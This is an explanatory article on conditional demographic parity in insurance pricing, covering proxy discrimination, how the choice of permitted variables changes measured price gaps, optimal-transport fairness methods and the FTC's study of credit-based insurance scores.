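# Conditional demographic parity and the choice of permitted variables in insurance pricing

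## How insurers sort people by risk, and why proxies are a problem

Conditional demographic parity is a fairness test for prices. An insurer passes if people from different protected groups, such as men and women, pay the same on average when they match on a chosen list of variables. If the only variable on the list is annual mileage, for example, the test compares men and women who drive the same distance. Colorado and New York State now require insurers to show that their pricing systems do not discriminate against protected groups. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, point out that the statistics these states specify amount to this test and a related one for proxies, although neither state mentions conditional demographic parity by name. The result depends heavily on the list, and actuaries (who calculate insurance prices), regulators and consumer advocates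 disagree about what belongs on it.

### From claims to prices

An insurer collects premiums from many people and pays the losses of a few. It cannot know who those few will be, so it starts from expected claims, the average amount it would pay per policy across many similar policies. This average is called the pure premium, and the insurer then adds expenses and profit.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 cars for a year and expects to pay €450,000 in claims (the figures are invented). With one price for everybody, the pure premium is €450. In the insurer's records, the 500 cars with small engines cost €320 each on average and the 500 with large engines cost €580. If the insurer charges those two amounts instead, engine size becomes a rating factor, and sorting drivers into the two groups is risk classification. Real tariffs combine many rating factors, such as age, postcode and claims history,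 and a statistical model predicts the expected claims for each combination.

Competition pushes insurers towards finer sorting. Barry and Charpentier (2022) explain in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* that a single rate would work if there were only one insurer. But if an insurer charges every driver €450 and a rival offers small-engine drivers €320, those drivers have reason to leave. The first insurer is then left with the large-engine drivers and loses €130 on each, which is an example of adverse selection. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, risk classification protects the insurer's solvency, keeps prices equitable among policyholders, and keeps cover available. The standard example of failure without it is the assessment societies of the nineteenth century, which sold life insurance at rates that ignored age.

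Classification also changes who bears which part of the uncertainty. Let Y be a person's claims and Θ a variable that would describe that person's risk perfectly. Barry and Charpentier split the variance of claims into two parts:

Var[Y] = E[Var(Y | Θ)] + Var(E[Y | Θ])

The first term is the variation due to luck among people with identical risk, which the insurer bears. The second is the predictable difference between people, which policyholders bear through unequal premiums. Insurers do not observe Θ, so they use the rating factors they have chosen to collect, which only approximate the underlying risk.

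Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *Insurance Pricing*, define the actuarially fair premium as expected claims given the policyholder's rating factors, μ(x) = E[Y | X = x], where Y is claims, X is the rating factors and x is one policyholder's values. The flat €450 is actuarially fair for an insurer with no rating factors, and €320 and €580 are actuarially fair for one that uses engine size. Both tariffs meet the definition and collect the total expected claims, so the definition does not determine which factors an insurer ought to use.

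Professional rules leave actuaries wide discretion over that choice. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005), the standard for US actuaries, treats rates as equitable, or fair, if differences between them reflect material differences in expected cost. It does not require actuaries to show that a rating factor causes the losses. A draft revision, open for comment until May 2024, keeps that position and adds a duty to consider the potential for "unintended bias". The board was still developing the revision in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

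### Protected attributes, direct and indirect discrimination

In insurance, "discrimination" often has its older, neutral meaning of telling things apart. An insurer discriminates in this sense when it charges more to insure cars with large engines, and few people object. The objections concern protected attributes, the traits on which law or policy restricts differences in treatment. Xin and Huang, in *Anti-discrimination Insurance Pricing*, list race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, age and disability as common examples, and note that the list varies by jurisdiction and line of business. For instance, European Union law has barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums in new private insurance contracts since 21 December 2012, while many jurisdictions elsewhere still allow it.

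In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) say that a pricing model avoids direct discrimination if it uses no protected attribute as a rating factor. To avoid indirect discrimination as well, the model must use the remaining variables in a way that does not let the protected attribute be inferred implicitly.

That second definition is narrower than the legal one. In EU law, indirect discrimination occurs where an apparently neutral factor puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, and an insurer can defend the factor if its aim is legitimate and the means are appropriate and necessary. Lindholm and his co-authors find two ideas in the legal concept: proxy discrimination, in which other variables stand in for the protected attribute, and a systematic disadvantage for the protected group, which US law calls disparate impact. The law firm Pinsent Masons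 gave motor insurers an example of each. Pricing on shoe size would use a direct stand-in for sex. Charging builders more because they crash more often could put men at a disadvantage, since more men than women are builders, even if the insurer had no interest in the driver's sex.

A pricing rule can disadvantage a group without using a proxy for membership in that group. If men drive more miles, and a mile costs the insurer the same whoever is driving, a mileage charge makes men pay more on average without using any information about sex.

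### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Insurers usually comply with a ban by leaving the attribute out of the model, and often they do not collect it at all. The motor example shows how far this works. Here are the same 1,000 drivers split by sex, with each group's expected claims.

| | Women | Men | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small engine | €300 (400 drivers) | €400 (100 drivers) | €320 |
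| Large engine | €500 (100 drivers) | €600 (400 drivers) | €580 |

A large engine adds €200 to expected claims for both women and men. Yet an insurer that deletes sex from its data and prices on engine size alone charges €320 for a small engine and €580 for a large one, a difference of €260. The extra €60 arises because four in five large-engine drivers are men, who have higher expected claims, and four in five small-engine drivers are women, who have lower ones. The price difference between engine sizes therefore partly reflects the effect of sex. A woman with a large engine pays €580, although her expected claims are €500.

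Lindholm and his co-authors write the general relation as a weighted average. The price that leaves out the protected attribute, the unaware price, is

μ(x) = μ(x, woman) × P(woman | x) + μ(x, man) × P(man | x)

For large engines this gives 500 × 0.2 + 600 × 0.8 = 580. The weights are the shares of women and men among people with rating factors x, and they change with x. The insurer doesn't have to intend this result, calculate the weights or know anyone's sex, because the weights are already built into the average claims of each class. If the other variables predicted sex perfectly, the unaware price would be the same as a price based openly on sex. Deleting the attribute works completely if it makes no difference to claims among people who match on the other variables, or if each group's share is the same at every value of x.

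Lindholm and colleagues work through an invented health insurance portfolio in which women make up 85% of the smokers and 30% of the non-smokers, and women claim more often than men. Overall, smokers make 0.229 claims per unit of exposure and non-smokers 0.176, a difference of about 0.053. Their counts imply a much smaller effect of smoking within each sex, about 0.027 among women and 0.007 among men. So if an insurer prices on smoking but not sex, most of the surcharge for smokers comes from their being more likely to be women.

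Variables that correlate with a protected attribute differ in how well they predict claims, so deleting all of them would remove some useful information. A policyholder's native language may be a good predictor of race but almost useless for predicting claims, so a model loses little without it. Diabetes may also correlate with race, but it directly predicts health costs. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), which proposes a way to detect proxies, describes the dilemma for practitioners, who must either drop such a variable and get a worse model or keep it and accept some regulatory risk. Postcodes, surnames and occupations all raise the same problem.

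Some insurers have used proxies on purpose. Barry and Charpentier recount that after race itself became a forbidden factor in the United States, insurers and other financial institutions drew boundaries around areas according to who lived there. A 1960s survey for the federal government found that many institutions refused to serve neighbourhoods that were mainly African-American, a practice known as redlining.

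Studies of pricing models suggest that the effect also appears without such intent. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) summarises an analysis of a motor portfolio in which standard models would charge young members of one minority ethnic group more than they would pay if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on price. In *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026), race was the third most important predictor in the fitted model, after age and years of education. Removing race still left a disparity between racial groups, probably partly because of correlated variables. However, a remaining gap may not come from proxies. *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014) notes that any difference between men's and women's premiums after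 the EU ban could come from reasonable pricing of characteristics that differ between the sexes, or from characteristics that act as proxies for sex.

Newer modelling methods make proxies harder to find. Some insurers' models may soon use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces by compressing raw data, instead of named variables that an actuary can inspect one at a time. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that an embedding may still contain information about a protected attribute even if a set of test models fails to recover it, since another model may detect a relationship that they missed.

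### The two roles of a variable

A rule about rating factors can therefore govern which variables an insurer may use to set the price, or which ones it may cite when a regulator finds that one group pays more than another. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) distinguishes the two explicitly. Non-protected variables may enter the prediction, but only a subset of them, the permitted variables, may also enter the fairness assessment.

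The tariff that ignores sex charges €320 for a small engine and €580 for a large one. Women pay €372 on average and men €528, because more men have large engines. For the same tariff and customers, the measured gap depends on whether engine size is a permitted variable. If it is not, the whole gap of €156 counts against the insurer. If it is, the test compares women and men with the same engine size, who pay the same, so the gap is zero.

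Permitting engine size also hides how much of the gap between men's and women's average premiums comes from the proxy effect. If the insurer charged only the €200 that a large engine adds for either sex, men would still pay €120 more than women on average. The other €36 of the gap comes from the proxy effect, but a test that treats engine size as a complete justification accepts both amounts without distinguishing them.

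European regulators also have to choose which variables to permit. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) allow factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". Motor insurers may price on engine size, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not on the driver's height or weight. All of these factors correlate with sex, so correlation alone cannot explain why only engine size is allowed.

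Boonen and his co-authors propose their own criterion, which requires a permitted variable to capture genuine differences in expected loss consistently across groups and not to act as a proxy for a protected attribute. Engine size in the example meets the first condition but fails the second. Many useful rating factors probably do the same, so the criterion leaves much open to dispute.

### Five views and three disputes

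The simplest view is that an insurer may use any variable that reliably predicts claims, and may cite it to explain a price gap. The US actuarial standard, which emphasizes expected cost, comes close to this view.

Others require that the variable itself help cause the loss. Barry and Charpentier report that plaintiffs in US class actions in the 1980s argued this way. The plaintiffs said that women's motor claims cost less because women drove fewer miles, so mileage was a legitimate factor and sex only approximated it.

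The adjustment view focuses on how the insurer uses a variable rather than on the variable itself. The insurer may keep engine size in the tariff once it has removed the part of the variable's effect that comes from its link with sex. Lindholm and his co-authors do this with a discrimination-free price, which averages over the protected attribute with the same weights for everyone.

On the necessity view, the insurer must justify the variable by naming a legitimate aim and showing that it needs the variable to achieve that aim. The EU defence to a charge of indirect discrimination has this form.

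On the last view, the list of permitted variables is a political choice. Even if a factor predicts losses, or causes them, a society may decide that people should not pay more because of it. Barry and Charpentier give the example of genetic data in health insurance.

These views differ on three practical matters. The first is the law, since a factor that is lawful in one line of insurance or one jurisdiction may be unlawful in another, and each view explains some of those rules better than others. The second is whether price gaps remain after controlling for risk. Huang and Hooker examined quotes from 34 motor insurers in Illinois and found that they were $34 to $158 a year higher in minority zip codes than in white zip codes of comparable risk. Their data describe areas, not individual drivers, and the result depends on which controls count as legitimate. The third is the effect of removing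 a variable. This usually makes predictions less accurate and creates cross-subsidies, in which some policyholders pay more than their expected claims while others pay less.

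## How permitted variables relax demographic parity

Conditional demographic parity modifies an older criterion, demographic parity, under which prices must not depend statistically on the protected attribute, whatever the reason for the difference. The older criterion has a strict form and a weaker one. Write π for the price, D for the protected attribute, and a and b for two groups. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, use the strict form, in which both groups have the same distribution of prices:

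P(π ≤ m | D = a) = P(π ≤ m | D = b) for every amount m

In the weaker form, which Boonen and colleagues use, only the averages must match:

E[π | D = a] = E[π | D = b]

Suppose everyone in group A pays €400, while half of group B pays €200 and half pays €600. Both groups pay €400 on average, so the prices satisfy the mean form, but only members of group B pay €600. The two forms are equivalent for a yes-or-no decision such as a loan approval. But they can differ a great deal for a continuous quantity such as a premium, as Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*.

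Neither form takes account of why prices differ, which can produce odd results in insurance. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of an insurer whose customers have two characteristics, X₁ and X₂. Expected claims equal X₁, so the insurer charges X₁. Among people with the same characteristics, the protected attribute makes no difference to claims, so the price contains no proxy effect. But X₁ has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected attribute among this insurer's customers, so the price fails demographic parity. A rival charging the same price would pass if the correlation were zero among its customers. The first insurer could comply only by charging everyone the same or by making the price depend on X₂, which has no effect on expected claims. Lindholm and colleagues conclude that strict demographic parity may be too restrictive for insurance, because the variables an insurer could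 use would depend on who buys from it.

### Comparing people who match

Computer scientists faced the same difficulty with automated decisions. In 2011 Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders argued in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* that existing methods removed too much of the gap between groups. If men and women receive different outcomes partly because their education levels differ, education explains that part of the gap, and only the rest needs correcting. Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013) later called the two parts "explainable" and "illegal" discrimination in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, called the explanatory variables "legitimate", a term that Ghassemi and colleagues adopted.

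Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017) state the idea in its most general form in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*. They argue that every claim of discrimination involves a comparison. A woman at a consulting firm who complains that she earns less than men in the same position thereby accepts that the firm may pay other positions differently, so position is the permitted variable in her complaint. Ritov, Sun and Zhao also apply the criterion to motor insurance quotes. Boonen and colleagues, drawing on work by Xin and Huang, state it for premiums in general.

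Let Xₚ be the permitted variables. The strict form of conditional demographic parity is

P(π ≤ m | Xₚ = x, D = a) = P(π ≤ m | Xₚ = x, D = b)

for every amount m and every value x that occurs in both groups. The mean form is

E[π | Xₚ = x, D = a] = E[π | Xₚ = x, D = b]

With no permitted variables, there is nothing to match people on, and the formulas reduce to demographic parity. If every rating factor is permitted, any price that ignores the protected attribute passes, as the engine-size tariff did, because people with identical rating factors pay the same. The unaware price therefore passes despite its proxy effects, and so does a tariff that doubles the premium in one postcode for no reason. Ritov and colleagues call the requirement "vacuous" if the permitted variables include proxies, such as zip code, which predicts race well in segregated areas.

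### An example with mileage and credit

Between these extremes, the result depends on which variables are permitted. Suppose a motor insurer expects claims of €300 from a low-mileage driver and €500 from a high-mileage driver, and €100 more from anyone with a poor credit record. It charges exactly these amounts and does not use group membership. In group A, 80% of drivers have low mileage, and 20% of drivers in each mileage band have poor credit. In group B, 40% have low mileage, and 50% in each band have poor credit.

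| Mileage and credit | Price | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, good | €300 | 64% | 20% |
| Low, poor | €400 | 16% | 20% |
| High, good | €500 | 16% | 30% |
| High, poor | €600 | 4% | 30% |

Group A pays €360 on average and group B €470. With no permitted variables, the whole difference of €110 counts against the insurer.

If the regulator permits mileage, conditional demographic parity compares drivers in the same mileage band. Low-mileage drivers pay €320 on average in group A and €350 in group B. High-mileage drivers pay €520 and €550. The gap is €30 in both bands, and it comes entirely from credit. Permitting credit instead of mileage leaves a gap of €80, and permitting both leaves none.

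An insurer with a €30 gap could remove it by dropping credit from the tariff or by persuading the regulator to add credit to the list of permitted variables. The calculation does not help in choosing between these options, because credit predicts claims equally well whichever list the regulator adopts.

### Why a longer list can widen the gap

In this example each addition to the list shrinks the gap, but that is not a general rule. The overall gap has two parts. Write A(x) and B(x) for the average price that each group pays at the value x of the permitted variable. Then

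overall gap = Σ P(x | b) × [B(x) − A(x)] + Σ A(x) × [P(x | b) − P(x | a)]

The first sum is the average gap between people in different groups with the same x. The second comes from the groups' different mixes of x. With mileage as x, the two sums are €30 and €80. Permitting mileage allows the €80, which is due to group B's higher mileage.

The two parts can also have opposite signs. If prices and mileage shares stay the same but 90% of group A and only 10% of group B have poor credit, group A saves €80 on average through lower mileage and loses €80 through worse credit. Both groups then pay €430 on average, so the insurer satisfies the mean form of demographic parity. Permitting mileage removes the saving from the comparison and leaves group A paying €80 more than group B on average within each mileage band. Permitting credit as well brings the gap back to zero.

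The same tariff therefore passes when the list of permitted variables is empty, fails when the list contains only mileage, and passes again when it contains mileage and credit. A regulator cannot infer from a pass on one list whether the tariff would pass on a longer or shorter one.

Ghassemi and colleagues give a similar invented example for loans. The lender approves half of the men and half of the women, but at every income level the approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for men. The women's higher incomes offset this disadvantage. Conditioning can also reverse a gap in real data. Ritov and colleagues recall that graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants in autumn 1973. Once researchers compared applicants to the same department, they found a small bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to more competitive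 departments.

Permitting a variable can widen the gap even if the price does not depend on that variable. In the example by Lindholm and colleagues, the protected attribute is a number, and the average price rises by 0.1 for each unit of it. If X₂ is permitted, their figures imply a rise of about 0.53 per unit, although the price depends only on X₁. The rise is larger because X₂ accounts for most of the variation in the protected attribute, and X₁ accounts for a larger share of what remains. If X₁ is permitted instead, the gap is zero. Lindholm and colleagues expected conditional criteria to behave much like unconditional ones on simple pricing problems, but in their example the gap depends heavily on which variable is permitted.

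A permitted variable relaxes demographic parity only if its distribution differs between the groups. If both groups had the same mileage distribution, the second sum in the formula would be zero, and equal prices within every band would mean equal prices overall. Permitting mileage would then make the test stricter, because the insurer could no longer offset a surcharge in one band with a discount in another.

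### Thin cells and missing comparisons

Each permitted variable divides the customers into smaller cells. Five variables with ten levels each produce 100,000 combinations, so an insurer with 200,000 policies would have an average of two per cell, and often both would belong to the same group. Averages within these cells would be mostly noise because they would be based on only one or two people.

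Some cells contain only one group. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore define the criterion only on the common support, meaning the values of the permitted variables that occur in both groups. If everyone in a rural territory belongs to group A, the insurer can charge them any price without failing the criterion, because there is nobody in group B to compare them with. If a permitted variable separated the groups completely, no comparisons would be possible and every tariff would pass.

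This problem arises immediately with continuous variables such as mileage, because hardly any two people drive exactly the same distance. Analysts have to group drivers into mileage bands, and the width of the bands affects the result. Suppose an insurer charges everyone €0.03 a mile. Among drivers who cover less than 10,000 miles, group A averages 6,000 and group B 8,000. If all these drivers are in one band, the test shows a gap of €60 even though they pay the same rate. Narrower bands would remove this false gap but leave fewer people in each band.

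Analysts must also decide how to combine the gaps from different cells into one figure. Ghassemi and colleagues describe a case with ten times as many women as men applying for loans, in which most women have high incomes, most men have low incomes, and only low-income men are at a disadvantage. With the income shares in their example, a 20-point gap among low-income applicants averages out to 2.9 points if every applicant counts equally and 7 points if the two sexes count equally. The first figure is smaller because few applicants overall have low incomes, although 60% of the men do.

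A common way round thin cells is to fit one regression to all the prices:

π = α + βx + γ × (1 if the person is in group b, otherwise 0)

The coefficient γ is then the estimated gap after controlling for the permitted variables x. The regression needs far less data than a table of cells because it assumes that the gap is the same at every value of x. But if group B pays €60 more than group A at low mileage and €60 less at high mileage, with equal numbers of each group in both bands, the estimate of γ is zero. The insurer then appears to pass although it fails in both bands. The regression also extrapolates to values of x found in only one group, so part of the estimate may not come from comparing the two groups.

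Ritov and colleagues' analysis of motor quotes shows that this assumption can fail in practice. They used 98,441 quotes for one customer profile, a 30-year-old female teacher with a 2016 Toyota Camry, whose zip code varied from quote to quote. Their permitted variable was the average liability payout per insured car in each zip code. They found violations of the strict form of the criterion at seven of nine large insurers in California, and at every insurer they tested in Illinois and Texas. However, the average payout covers all drivers in an area, so it may be a poor guide to the teacher's expected claims.

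For one company, Garrison Property and Casualty, the area's risk, its share of white residents, and the product of the two were all highly significant in a regression predicting the premium. The significant product term means that the racial gap varied with risk, which a single γ cannot show. Assuming that Garrison insured the same number of cars in every zip code, white customers paid an average of $1.54 less than predicted after controlling for risk, and other customers paid an average of $1.65 more. Within each group, the differences from the predicted premium had a standard deviation of more than $25, so these averages describe only a small part of the variation.

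How analysts define the groups can matter as much as which variables they control for. Ritov and colleagues found that Progressive's quotes in California violated parity when they used the minority share of each zip code as a continuous variable. When they divided zip codes into two classes instead, they found no significant violation with the cut-off at a 20% minority share, but a clear violation with the cut-off at 50%.

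### Building the criterion into a model

An insurer can guarantee conditional parity by pricing on the permitted variables alone, since people who match on them will then pay the same. But it loses the information about claims in the other rating factors. It could also fit a separate model in each cell and equalize prices there, but this again requires enough data in every cell. Ghassemi and colleagues keep all the variables and train one model on all the data, with a penalty for conditional gaps. Their method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

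1. The analyst chooses the permitted variable and divides it into levels, such as mileage bands.
2. At each level, the program measures how far apart the two groups' predictions are. Suppose three low-mileage drivers in group A would pay €300, €320 and €340, and three in group B would pay €330, €370 and €410. The cheapest way to turn one set of prices into the other is to pair them in order. The moves are €30, €50 and €70, an average of €50, which is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets.
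3. The program combines the distances from all levels into one figure, the conditional demographic disparity. One version of the method, FairLeap, takes a weighted average. The other, FairBiT, solves a single transport problem in which moving anyone to a different level costs so much that the best solution never does it.
4. Training minimizes the prediction error plus λ times this disparity, where λ sets the weight on fairness. Exact distances are slow to compute, so the program uses a smooth approximation that standard training methods can handle.
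5. The analyst repeats the training with different values of λ and chooses among the resulting combinations of accuracy and disparity.

The penalty covers the whole distribution, so the method aims at the strict form of the criterion. It needs the protected attribute during training but not when the company quotes a price. One team could hold the protected data and tell the modellers only how each adjustment to the model would change the penalty, which may suit insurers that keep such data from their pricing staff.

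Ghassemi and colleagues tested the method on four public datasets, none of them from insurance. In the first, a model predicted whether each of 1,885 people had ever used cannabis, with gender as the protected attribute and education as the permitted variable. In the second, the model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, with sex protected and occupation permitted. In the third, it predicted law students' first-year grades, with gender protected and the admission test (LSAT) score permitted. The table gives averages over ten runs for three models: one with no penalty, one with the largest FairBiT penalty they tried, and one that used only the permitted variable.

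| Data and accuracy measure | No penalty | Largest FairBiT penalty | Permitted variable only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis use, AUC | 0.85 (disparity 0.082) | 0.81 (0.002) | 0.60 (0.001) |
| Income, AUC | 0.83 (0.080) | 0.80 (0.035) | 0.55 (about 0) |
| Law school grades, squared error | 0.76 (0.047) | 0.80 (0.001) | 0.81 (0.003) |

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For squared error, lower is better.

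On the cannabis data, the penalty removed nearly all the disparity with a modest loss of predictive performance. A smaller penalty achieved most of that reduction with even less loss, cutting the disparity to 0.013 with an AUC of 0.84. A similar penalty aimed at plain demographic parity did worse on both measures, with a disparity of 0.036 and an AUC of 0.79 at its largest setting.

The law school results are less encouraging, because the penalized model was hardly more accurate than one that used the LSAT score alone. The fourth dataset concerned violent crime in 1,994 American communities. FairBiT removed about three quarters of the average disparity across income levels while its error rose from 0.02 to 0.03. When it removed about 94%, its error was 0.04, the same to two decimals as the error of a model that used only median income, the permitted variable. The method seems to help most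 when the other variables contain a lot of information unrelated to the protected attribute. These datasets do not show how often that is true for insurance claims.

### Correcting finished prices, and the link to counterfactual fairness

An insurer can also leave its model alone and adjust the prices afterwards. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, derive the most accurate correction of this kind. It ranks each person against members of the same group at the same level of the conditioning variable, looks up the price at that rank in every group, and averages those prices using the groups' shares of the population:

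fair price = Σₛ wₛ × (price at the same rank in group s)

In the earlier example of six low-mileage drivers, with groups of equal size, the driver with the lowest price in each group would pay the average of €300 and €330, which is €315. The middle drivers would pay €345, and those with the highest prices would pay €375. Both groups would then have the same prices within the band.

Under the correction, a driver in group A whose original price was €340 pays €375, while a driver in group B whose original price was €330 pays €315. The insurer must know each customer's group to calculate these prices, and it charges people with similar expected claims very different amounts because of their group. A ban on using the attribute, such as the EU's rule on sex, would seem to prohibit this. Boonen and colleagues found the same weakness when they applied a version of the correction without permitted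 variables to two motor insurance datasets.

Partial corrections lose relatively little accuracy. If the insurer charges the average of the original and the fully corrected price, the distance between the groups halves, but the added squared error is only a quarter of that from the full correction. The quality of a correction also depends on the amount of data. Generali Lince and colleagues show that, with a continuous conditioning variable, their guaranteed limit on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly as the inverse cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as many people. They also prove that no method can estimate the ideal prices at a faster rate in general.

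The main theoretical result of Generali Lince and colleagues connects conditional parity with counterfactual fairness. A price is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, allowing for how group membership would have changed the person's other characteristics. They prove that, under their causal model, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to strict demographic parity conditional on a latent variable V, a trait that nobody observes directly. In their example, V is a student's intrinsic ability. Group membership and ability together influence coursework, which in turn influences later grades.

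The proof requires V to be independent of the protected attribute and recoverable from the observed data. Because V has the same distribution in every group, conditioning on it makes the test stricter than plain demographic parity. The test then permits none of the gap between groups, whereas conditioning on an observed variable such as mileage permits part of it.

Their experiments confirm that plain parity is not enough. On law school data for Black and white students, their correction and one that enforces only plain parity each raised the prediction error by about 5%. Their correction left 0.9% of the original violation of counterfactual fairness, while the other left 8.8%. But the results depended heavily on how they estimated V. With a neural network, their correction left 20% of the violation, and the plain parity correction made the violation more than sixteen times as large.

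To use this result, an insurer would need a counterpart to ability, perhaps a driver's underlying carefulness, that group membership does not affect and that the insurer can infer from its data. Mileage and credit records do not qualify, because group membership can affect where people live and work and how lenders have treated them. Matching customers on mileage or credit therefore does not make prices counterfactually fair.

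## The view that predicting claims is enough

In the earlier example with mileage and credit, the regulator had to decide whether to permit credit records as a pricing variable. On the actuarial view, the regulator should permit them, because drivers with poor credit cost the insurer €100 more than other drivers with the same mileage. On this view, a price difference is unfair only if it fails to reflect a difference in expected claims, so it does not matter that poor credit is more common in group B.

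US state laws commonly prohibit rates that are "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory". An excessive rate is too high for the cover it buys, and an inadequate one is too low to pay the claims. Actuaries usually read "unfairly discriminatory" as another comparison between price and cost. Barry and Charpentier cite an early version from 1909, when the Kansas insurance regulator defined a rating as "not unfairly discriminatory" if it treated similar people alike. If "similar" means similar in expected claims, charging everyone the same can also be unfair, because low-risk customers pay part of the cost of insuring high-risk ones.

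In some places this argument can even justify using a protected attribute. Xin and Huang note that insurers can often get an exemption by showing that the attribute is actuarially justified. EU law had such an exemption for sex, allowing proportionate price differences based on accurate actuarial data, but the European Court of Justice struck it down in 2011.

### What an actuary has to show

In the United States, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005) allows an actuary to demonstrate that a characteristic is related to claims by showing that it correlates with actual or reasonably anticipated claims experience. The evidence may be statistical, or it may come from clinical experience or expert opinion. Sometimes the actuary can infer the relationship without any specific demonstration, as with drivers whose eyesight is seriously impaired and uncorrected.

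Statistical evidence is reliable only with enough data, a requirement actuaries call credibility. Suppose one driver in ten makes a claim each year. A class of 100 drivers averages ten claims a year, but chance typically moves the number up or down by about three, or 30%. In a class of 10,000 drivers, the typical variation is about 3%. Larger classes give more reliable averages but also mix people with different risks, so the standard leaves actuaries to balance reliability against similarity of risk.

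The variable should also improve the prediction of claims beyond what the factors already in the tariff achieve. If young drivers have both worse credit and more accidents, a simple comparison of good and poor credit will attribute part of the effect of age to credit. The standard requires actuaries to consider such connections and adjust for them if they matter. A model that includes age, territory and claims history alongside credit can estimate what credit adds to the prediction for drivers who are alike in those other respects.

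A relationship that appears in one year's data may be a coincidence. If an analyst tests 200 useless variables at the usual 5% significance level, about ten will appear to predict claims. The standard has no explicit test of stability, but actuaries should consider whether the pattern across classes is reasonable and compare the system with new experience when they review it.

Actuaries need not show that a variable causes claims, but the Actuarial Standards Board's proposed revision of *Risk Classification*, not yet adopted, would require a "rational explanation" that the relationship is not obscure, irrelevant or arbitrary. An insurer could defend pricing by star sign under the 2005 text if star signs reliably predicted claims, but under the draft it would also need a plausible reason why they did.

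Both versions include considerations other than prediction. The 2005 standard also requires that an insurer be able to determine a characteristic objectively, and it lists "acceptability" among the practical matters an actuary may weigh. The draft says that appropriateness may depend on societal practices. But neither text requires an actuary to reject a predictive variable because it correlates with a protected attribute, unless the law requires it.

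### Credit scores as a test case

Credit-based insurance scores are a hard case for this view, because insurers can show that the scores predict claims but have trouble explaining why. A score is a single number based on a person's credit history, including information such as late payments, bankruptcies, debts relative to credit limits and recent applications for credit. US insurers began using these scores in the mid-1990s, and by 2007 all major motor insurers used them, although a few states effectively banned them.

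In 2003 Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, to study the effects of credit-based insurance scores. *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) used data from five insurers with 27% of the motor market, covering policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. The agency added the median income of each customer's neighbourhood, and data on race and ethnicity from Social Security records. It also obtained claims records from a separate industry database to check the insurers' figures.

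The agency divided customers into ten equal groups by score. For damage to other people's property, insurers paid out nearly twice as much per customer in the lowest-scoring group as in the highest. After the agency controlled for age, driving history and other standard factors, the ratio was 1.7. Low scorers mainly made more claims, not larger ones, except under comprehensive cover, which includes theft. Earlier studies had found similar patterns. An actuary at MetLife reported in 2000 that customers with the worst credit records were often about 50% riskier than those with the best in motor insurance, and over 90% riskier in home insurance.

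Scores distinguish between groups much better than between individuals. Even in the lowest-scoring tenth, customers made only 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars, so the great majority made none in a given year. In the six months after the insurers' data ended, scores predicted comprehensive claims as well as before, but their relationship with collision claims was much weaker. Those later figures did not control for other risk factors.

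The FTC considered several explanations. People who are careful with money may also drive carefully, and people under financial stress may be less attentive or more likely to claim for minor damage. Low scorers may also drive more miles or spend less on maintenance. The agency could test only the last of these. If poor maintenance were the main reason, scores should matter much less for new cars, which have had little time to deteriorate. But among owners of the newest cars, the lowest scorers were 1.68 times as risky as the highest, compared with 1.81 times among owners of the oldest. The agency concluded that it could not tell which explanation, if any, was correct.

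In hearings on credit scoring, public representatives argued that scores predict whether people file a claim after an accident, not whether they have one, according to a 2019 study by Kiviat that Barry and Charpentier describe. That explanation fits the FTC's liability results less well, since the other party usually seeks payment. On the actuarial view, the distinction makes no difference, because an insurer's costs depend on the claims it receives.

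### How far the scores act as a proxy

In the FTC's data, about 26% of African American customers had scores in the lowest tenth and 3% had scores in the highest tenth. For Hispanic customers, the figures were 19% and 5%. Adding scores to the model raised average predicted claims by 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics, and lowered them by 1.6% for non-Hispanic whites and 4.9% for Asians. The agency used predicted claims instead of premiums because insurers had set many of the premiums in its data without using scores.

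If scores worked only as a proxy for race, they would not predict claims among people of the same race. The agency found that claims generally fell as scores rose within every racial and ethnic group, although small samples made some of the results erratic. It then added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to the model to separate their effects from that of the scores. The table compares predicted claims for the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring tenths of customers. The last column shows how much of the lowest-scoring group's extra risk disappeared after the agency added those variables.

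| Coverage | Ratio without race and income | Ratio with race and income | Reduction in extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury liability | 2.20 | 2.10 | 8% |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 | 10% |
| Comprehensive | 1.95 | 1.74 | 22% |

The scores kept their full effect for property damage liability. The agency advised caution about the comprehensive figure because its data did not measure local theft risk well, and the race variable may have partly reflected that risk.

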